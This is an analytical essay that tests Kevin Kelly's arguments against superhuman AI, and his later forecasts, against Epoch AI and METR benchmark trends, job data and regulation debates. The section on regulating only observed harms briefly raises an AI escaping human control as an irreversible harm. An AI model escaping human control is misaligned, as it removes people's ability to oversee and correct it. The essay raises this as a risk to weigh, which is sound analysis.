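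Trade-offs also apply only when resources are fixed. A designer with fixed hardware must give up memory to gain speed, but one with twice the hardware may get more of both, and AI companies have multiplied their computing power many times. A generalist can also use specialists, as a person uses a calculator.

The evidence no longer supports Kelly's stronger claim, that a do-everything mind would do "a bunch of things okay, but none of them very well". When he wrote, the most famous AI was a specialist. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go players, could do nothing else. Since then, language models trained mainly to predict the next word of ordinary text have overtaken many systems built for single language tasks. The New Atlantis response predicted that AI research would produce really interesting minds only when it abandoned the idea of general intelligence, but a general-purpose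 model found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Specialists still win at some tasks, including chess.

### Human thought on silicon

Believers in the singularity infer from the Church-Turing thesis that a silicon computer could run a human mind, since the thesis holds that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can. Kelly replies that this equivalence assumes unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, so a process that runs quickly in living tissue might run uselessly slowly on a chip. He concludes that only something very like brain tissue will think very much as humans do. He adds that such tissue would be expensive, and that the more it resembled a brain, the more sense it would make to have a child instead, which takes nine months.

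Kelly is right that the thesis guarantees nothing about speed, but it doesn't follow that silicon is too slow. Whether it is depends on how much of the brain's activity a machine would have to copy. Kaura expects an exact copy to be inefficient and sees no need for one, since much of what a brain does is noise and redundancy.

The larger difficulty is that a machine can outperform people without thinking as they do. Kelly considers an alien way of thinking the "chief asset" of AI, and he compares AI to the aeroplane, which has a propeller and fixed wings, unlike any bird. Aeroplanes also fly much faster than birds, so the comparison suggests that an unfamiliar design can be better.

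### Limits and growth

Kelly points out that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, and infers that reason is finite too. He then asks why humans could not already be at or near the maximum.

A finite limit can still be very far away. The speed of light is a limit, but it is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly also says that calculators and search engines already exceed people in some dimensions. Humans therefore can't be at the maximum in those dimensions, which undercuts his own question. Kaura grants that intelligence can't be infinite but adds that an AI could be dangerous without infinite intelligence.

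Kelly lists more than twenty kinds of mind that people might one day consider superior to their own, rather than a single highest kind. They include a very slow mind with a vast memory, a hive of smart minds that does not know it is a hive, and a mind that can imagine a greater one but can't build it. The list also includes Good's intelligence explosion, in the form of a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still.

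Kelly doubted that AI was growing exponentially, by which he meant that it "doubles in power on some regular interval". He could find such growth only in the inputs, such as processors and storage. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI advances by levels. Each new level, he said, takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity, but the supply of both is growing exponentially, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kurzweil added that he was still comfortable with his forecast of human-level AI by 2029.

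Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. He compared it to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago, rather than a nuclear one, and said the results would be "extra-human" more than superhuman. But Kurzweil had conceded less than Kelly thought. Steady steps can have explosive effects if each one multiplies what a machine can do, and Kurzweil's date depended only on how many steps were left.

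The essay ends with the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose members prayed for the return of the wartime planes that had dropped goods on their islands. Kelly suggests that people may wait for superhuman AI in the same way, decade after decade. The comparison illustrates what the belief would look like if it were false, but gives no reason to think it is false.

Kelly was more cautious than his title suggests. He wrote that he could be wrong, that the chance of a singularity was "greater than zero", and that he agreed with OpenAI's wider aim of building friendly AIs that share human values. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which is worth preparing for but should not dictate climate policy or city planning. The comparison works only if the two risks are similarly small. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large impact from craters and orbits, but Kelly gave no figure for AI,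 so his policy advice depends on the strength of his other claims.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines whether AI models that do well on one test also do well on others. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a standard method to find the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. This single combination captured about half of the variation, and every test counted positively towards it. In a separate analysis, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the models in the same order. Pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, had a median of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same field.

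These figures are evidence against the idea that improving one ability usually weakens another. But they overstate how closely the abilities are related, because the comparison spans several years and newer models beat much older ones on nearly every test.

Epoch also offers two explanations for the pattern. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or companies may be improving many unrelated abilities separately because customers want them all. Epoch found slight evidence for the second explanation in a weaker pattern, in which models were good at long tasks with software tools but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this as typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Kelly's view of intelligence fits the second explanation better. Even so, companies could build something like Machine B if they could afford to improve every ability in turn.

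The leading models still differ in their strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score across Epoch's benchmarks and set a record in mathematics. Lee also reports that it scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Correlations between models reveal little about how each ability compares with a person's. To make that comparison, Epoch has tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it expects of human work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,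 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

A 17-point gap between models with the same overall score is good evidence for Kelly's view that a single number leaves out a lot. His prediction that no single AI would do everything better than people also still held in late 2026. The best models resembled Machine A more than Machine B, but they were far more general than he had thought possible.

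### How fast AI is improving

Two measures are now relevant to Kelly's claim, which he repeated in 2025, that AI's abilities are not growing exponentially. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, as Epoch AI explains, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale and gives more credit for doing well on harder tests. In September 2026 Epoch calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put the record at 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2. The rise in the best score looks like a fairly straight line on a chart.

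The other measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

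The two charts look very different, but the formulas behind them are nearly the same, as Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, shows. Epoch's index assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. METR's formula for the chance of success on a task is

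P = σ(α(log h − log t))

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The logarithm of the horizon does the job in METR's formula that capability does in Epoch's. Adding a fixed amount to a logarithm multiplies the original quantity by a fixed factor, so steady gains on the index go with repeated doublings of the horizon. At the current rates, one doubling corresponds to about four index points.

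Kelly uses loudness as a comparison. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, on which each increase of ten means ten times the power. A sound that gains ten decibels a year rises in a straight line on a chart of decibels and exponentially on a chart of power, and both charts are correct.

Sound has a physical quantity that multiplies, but Lewis argues that intelligence has no such quantity and that neither chart measures it. The index has no true zero, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 174 is therefore not 16 percent smarter than GPT-5, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Taking the horizon literally also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so on that scale a single update would have achieved more than all previous work on AI.

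Statisticians have found other reasons to treat the horizon as approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any particular horizon.

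Whether Kelly's claim holds depends on what is being measured. Nobody can say whether intelligence doubles, because no scale gives "twice as smart" a meaning. This supports his complaint about missing metrics, but it also undermines his statement that AI was "clearly not increasing exponentially", which would need such a metric. The length of software tasks that AI can complete does double at regular intervals, so Kelly was wrong to think that only the inputs could grow that way. Task length is also more useful than intelligence for judging how soon AI will change the world, since employers pay for finished work.

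The doubling may not extend to every kind of work. Most of METR's tasks have a checkable answer, and companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is harder to train models by reward on such work, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

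## Kelly's own AI forecasts and his writing since 2022

Most of Kelly's own AI forecasts are more about how widely AI will spread than how clever it will become. Several are specific enough to score.

### Cheap intelligence on tap

For 2009, the online magazine Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly answered that it would be cheap, powerful AI, available wherever people use electricity. He thought this AI didn't need to be superhuman or even humanlike, because being everywhere mattered more than being smart. People would use it for cancer research, but the real disruption would come from putting a little intelligence into vending machines, shoes, tax returns and cars. He also predicted that the first genuine AI would probably emerge from the web rather than from a standalone supercomputer, and that it would get smarter each time someone clicked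 on a link.

He developed the idea in an October 2014 article for Wired, which credited AI's revival to three breakthroughs: cheap parallel computing on graphics chips, very large data sets, and better algorithms for training neural networks. Kelly expected companies to sell AI over the internet as power companies sell electricity, and thousands of start-ups to add AI to existing products. He thought an AI with more users would learn more and so attract still more users, leaving two or three big firms in charge. He also predicted that Google's main product would be AI, not search, by 2024. His 2016 book *The Inevitable* used the word "cognifying" for adding cheap machine intelligence to an existing product or process. The book repeated his earlier forecast that automation would replace 70 percent of today's occupations before the end of the century.

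The utility forecast came true. AI companies now rent out their models over the internet, and other firms build products on them without training their own. Kelly also picked the right three breakthroughs, although naming them in 2014 was more a diagnosis than a forecast. He might accept that description, since he writes in *Predicting the Present* (Kelly, 2026) that all predictions of the future are "really just predictions of the present".

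The Google forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading. Search advertising still brought in more than half the revenue of Google's parent company in 2024, though Google had begun putting AI-written answers above its search results.

Kelly was half right about AI's origins. Companies trained language models on text that people had put on the web, but they did so in their own enormous data centers. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly (2026) concedes that AI today is "probably the most centralized it will ever be". He now attributes this to cost, because the most reliable way to make AI smarter is to make it bigger, and few organisations can afford that. As he predicted in 2014, a few firms dominate, but not for the reason he gave then.

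Kelly's clearest miss is his forecast about AI in everyday objects. In an August 2026 post on The Technium, he wrote that the "internet of things", in which every object would have its own chip and connection, "did not happen". He had also expected that people would not at first recognise the new AI as intelligence, because it would be faceless. Instead, most people met it as a chatbot with a name and immediately began arguing about how intelligent it was. Nobody can test his claim that AI will be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification, because there is no unit for measuring disruption, and it is too early to judge his forecast about occupations.

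### Image generators and latent space

Kelly was writing about generative AI before ChatGPT's release. *Training AIs to Make Art* (Kelly, 2022), published in July, addressed working artists. In a Wired article that November, he called image generators "engines of wow". He distinguished everyday creativity from the rare kind that changes a field, argued that machines had made the everyday kind easy to produce, and described the best results as joint work by a person and a machine.

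In July 2026 Kelly explained on The Technium how he thinks AI models work. In his account, a trained model has a *latent space*, an internal map on which every concept is a direction. To redo someone's sketch as a watercolour by Winslow Homer, the model moves the sketch in the Homer direction. Concepts can also be roughly added and subtracted, so that king − man + woman = queen. Kelly says the space has billions of dimensions, but he is counting the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The latent spaces of published models have thousands of dimensions. He also treats truth as a direction that a model can follow towards a correct answer. This is too simple, because models sometimes invent facts, and Kelly himself mentions the hallucinations of older models.

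The post also departs from "Thinkism". Kelly expects future latent spaces to "mimic physics exactly", so that simulations can replace initial experiments and speed up science. In 2017 he had argued that a simulation can run faster than reality only by leaving something out. By that argument, simulations could still replace the initial experiments, but one that mimicked physics exactly could not run faster than reality.

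In September 2026 Kelly argued that training AI on copyrighted works should count as fair use in American law. His main reason is that a model stores relationships among works rather than copies, and that nobody can turn its latent space back into the originals. He grants that models can produce verbatim quotations, but suggests these may come from secondary sources such as reviews. This defence is weak, because a copyright holder may not care where the model got a passage it can reproduce.

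### Jobs and the speed of adoption

Kelly's fullest statement about the pace of change is The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025). He wrote it in November 2024 and posted it the following August, adding that he thought it still held up. His message was "We have time." Even if AI stopped improving, he wrote, people and organisations would need 5 to 10 years to absorb what already existed. The reasons are cost and the need for companies to reorganise around AI, as they once redesigned their buildings and hierarchies around electric motors and telephones. As far as he could determine, only several hundred people had lost their jobs to AI by 2024, mostly translators and a few help-desk workers.

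Kelly's count covers people who lost a job and could blame AI for it. It leaves out jobs that disappear because a company stops hiring. If an industry with a million workers gave some of its work to chatbots and its workforce shrank by 5 percent without any dismissals, it would have 50,000 fewer jobs, and the count would include none of them.

Kelly wrote that the number would change, so it describes 2024 and doesn't predict later years. But he also treated it as evidence that society has time to adapt. That evidence is weak, because the count misses unfilled vacancies and would therefore show the change late.

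Kelly estimated how long it would take to fully incorporate AI into organisations and lives, and that period ends somewhere between 2029 and 2034. Individuals took up chatbots quickly, but opening an account is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a bank. He based the estimate on AI not improving, and it has since improved. Better AI gives companies more to absorb, but it could also do some of the reorganising for them.

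Kelly gave slow technical progress as another reason for patience, because he still thought that only AI's inputs were growing exponentially. His later figures contradict this. In October 2026 he wrote that the computing needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, which is an exponential improvement in efficiency.

His tone on jobs has changed too. In 2024 he stressed how few people AI had replaced. *A Proposal for Universal National Service*, published on The Technium in late 2026, recommends outdoor work, health care and data collection partly because some of these tasks will probably be among the last that AI takes over. In *New Units of Knowledge*, Kelly (2026) also allows that AI "may not be a 'normal technology'". That phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did.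 Kelly had relied on the same comparison to argue for patience.

In the November post, Kelly asks why anyone would still buy another person's work if everyone had an AI that could make anything. He answers that AI will always cost something, that different AIs will be good at different tasks, and that work unlike what the big models produce will become scarce and valuable. These are plausible reasons to expect trade to continue, but they don't show that most people would earn as much from it as they do now.

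### What language models lack

The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* describes the state of AI in February 2026. Kelly divides humanlike intelligence into three parts:

- knowledge reasoning, which comes from absorbing books and other text;
- world sense, a grasp of how objects behave in space and time;
- continuous learning, the ability to improve on the job.

Kelly writes that language models already greatly exceed people at the first. They have only some of the second, which is why few robots are at work, and they lack the third. He argues that an AI can't hold a real job if it forgets a correction by the next conversation, and that the next sudden jump in ability will probably come when someone solves this problem.

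His example of world sense is Waymo, whose driverless cars he considers better than human drivers. In the company's own studies, its cars had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But a driverless car can be safer on average and still misread a scene that most drivers would understand.

Kelly exaggerates how little AI agents learn. He wrote that models get smarter no more than once a year, but Epoch tested two successive versions of Claude Fable in October and November 2026. Agents can also load what developers call skills, which Kelly himself describes as folders of instructions and files. If someone writes a correction into such a folder, the agent can follow it the next day without a change to the underlying model. This is cruder than human learning, but it weakens the claim that an agent must repeat every mistake.

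Epoch found that no model met its standard for an employee, which fits Kelly's conclusion but only partly fits his explanation. Settling for a first attempt and missing the key finding are failures of judgment within a single task, and a better memory might not fix them.

Kelly has bet on how long robots will take to develop physical skill. The writer Craig Mod thinks robots will beat the best human basketball players by 2040, and Kelly bet him a round of gelato that they won't. Kelly gave the terms on The Technium in September 2026. For Mod to win, a full team of robots, none bigger than a professional player, must beat the best professionals in a regulation game under the usual rules.

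He gives three reasons for his confidence. A person uses perhaps 400 watts playing basketball, while a robot under heavy load uses about 2,000. Robots break when they fall. And a machine that shoots, sprints, jumps and dribbles well is much harder to build than one that does any one of these. The energy argument is weaker than it looks, because a robot using 2,000 watts for all 48 minutes of a professional game would need 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which about seven kilograms of lithium-ion cells can store, and the rules allow substitutes. The other two reasons are better. This forecast has a date and agreed conditions, which makes it the easiest of Kelly's to score.

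### A missing theory of intelligence

In 2017 Kelly stated as a fact that intelligence has many dimensions, but in his August 2026 Technium post *Without a theory of intelligence* he wrote that nobody knows whether it has one or many. He also wrote that nobody knows how to measure intelligence, how much energy it needs, or whether humans and machines share a common ingredient.

Kelly compares AI developers to the engineers who built steam engines for decades without a theory of heat. Those engineers wasted years on inefficient designs before they learned that an engine's power depends on a difference in temperature, not on temperature alone. A theory of intelligence might show whether today's language models reach 1 percent or 90 percent of what their chips could physically support. Kelly also sees a "good chance" that real alignment, the task of giving AI values that suit people, will require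 such a theory. Developers may need to know what thinking should look like inside a model before they can build in core values as well as rules.

Kelly did not retreat steadily from his earlier view. The 2024 memo repeated that intelligence is "multidimensional", and in February 2026 he was still "confident" about its three main components. In an undated interview, Every's *Transcript*, he was more tentative, suspecting that intelligence is a compound, like salt, but allowing that there could be a single universal intelligence. As evidence for a compound, he cited "mixture of experts" models, which he took to combine different kinds of thinking. This is weak evidence, because the "experts" are parts of one network that developers train together, mainly to save computation, and they need not match kinds of thinking such as deduction or memory.

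Kelly still expects a great variety of minds, none of which will think like a person. But he no longer claims to know that intelligence itself is many things. This matters for his 2017 essay, which presented its claims as better supported than the believers' assumptions. If, as he now writes, "we can never predict what AI will do" without a theory, his assurance that there is plenty of time is also a guess.

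### Swarms and personal AIs

In his October 2026 Technium post "Swarm Intelligence", Kelly describes a world 50 years ahead that he thinks is more likely than one dominated by a single giant AI. Countless small AIs, some barely smarter than an insect, run in vehicles, buildings and devices, and people notice them no more than they notice air. The AIs check, guide and maintain one another, and together can do things that none can do alone.

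The idea goes back to Kelly's 1994 book *Out of Control*, a study of hives and other systems that organise themselves from the bottom up. Toohey (2026) reports in *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* that Kelly now regards language models as proof of the book's thesis. The new post closely resembles his 2009 forecast of an unnoticed background intelligence, but sets the date half a century later.

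Kelly expects a swarm of AIs to be hard to run. It would lock up if its parts were connected too densely and break apart if they were connected too loosely, so he names sudden collapse as a prime danger. He also expects swarms to produce scams, parasites and hostile agents. No institution would control the whole swarm, and he admits that nobody has a practical way to assign blame when harm comes from many AIs interacting. He proposes insurance, ratings of agents' trustworthiness, and methods for tracing how much each agent contributed to an outcome.

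Kelly made a shorter-term forecast in a talk in China on 22 September 2026. According to Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026), he expects that within five years 99 percent of AI will have no contact with people, because agents will mostly negotiate and trade with other agents. Whether this proves correct in 2031 will depend on what is counted, since a single human request that sets off 99 exchanges between agents already meets the figure if each exchange counts.

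A swarm would require AI to become much less centralised, and Kelly expects falling costs to bring this about. He estimates that better algorithms and chips together halve the cost of a given capability every six to seven months, and that training a new model today costs half a billion dollars. After ten years, or 17 to 20 halvings, the same training would cost between about $500 and $3,500. His conclusion that individuals could then train their own AI follows from his numbers.

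But the trend would have to last a decade. Epoch has suggested that many gains in algorithms may help mainly at large scale, which would make them less useful to someone training a model at home. The owner would also get the AI of 2026 in 2036. Kelly replies that it would be good enough for 99 percent of most jobs. That may be true of household chores, but a lawyer whose opponent rents a far stronger model would probably want one too.

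### Regulating only observed harms

In the 2024 memo, Kelly accused "doomers" of wanting to regulate imagined harms rather than real ones. He wanted concern about AI to be proportionate to its actual harms and benefits, and he judged the actual harms to be "almost nil". This position applies the proactionary principle to AI and has the same weakness on irreversible harm.

AI's rapid progress makes the problem worse. By METR's measure, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, if a government took two years to respond to the first serious harm, its rules would apply to AIs that could handle tasks a hundred times as long. An AI-assisted pandemic or an AI that escaped human control might also do too much damage for anyone to apply what they learned from it.

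Some of the people who build AI take such outcomes seriously. Gilman reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of human extinction this decade above ten percent. Gilman also reports the criticism that this number seems to have no basis. The number is an opinion, but anyone following a rule that counts only observed harm would ignore the warning even if the reasons for it were excellent.

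Kelly's answer in 2024 was that AI improves slowly enough to leave time for correction, so his rule is only as safe as that forecast. He came closer to a direct answer in his July 2026 essay on protopia, which calls for institutions that prevent catastrophes through work such as asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring. He adds that people create many inventions to avoid "the easy disasters we can imagine". These are precautions against imagined harms, which he had criticised in the AI debate, but he does not list AI among the disasters to prevent.

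"Swarm Intelligence" goes further and proposes fences, permissions and isolation for systems that do not yet exist. In the essay on a theory of intelligence, Kelly also complains that developers are aligning AI by "unscientific trial and error", although he thinks society should handle new technology in general by trial and error.
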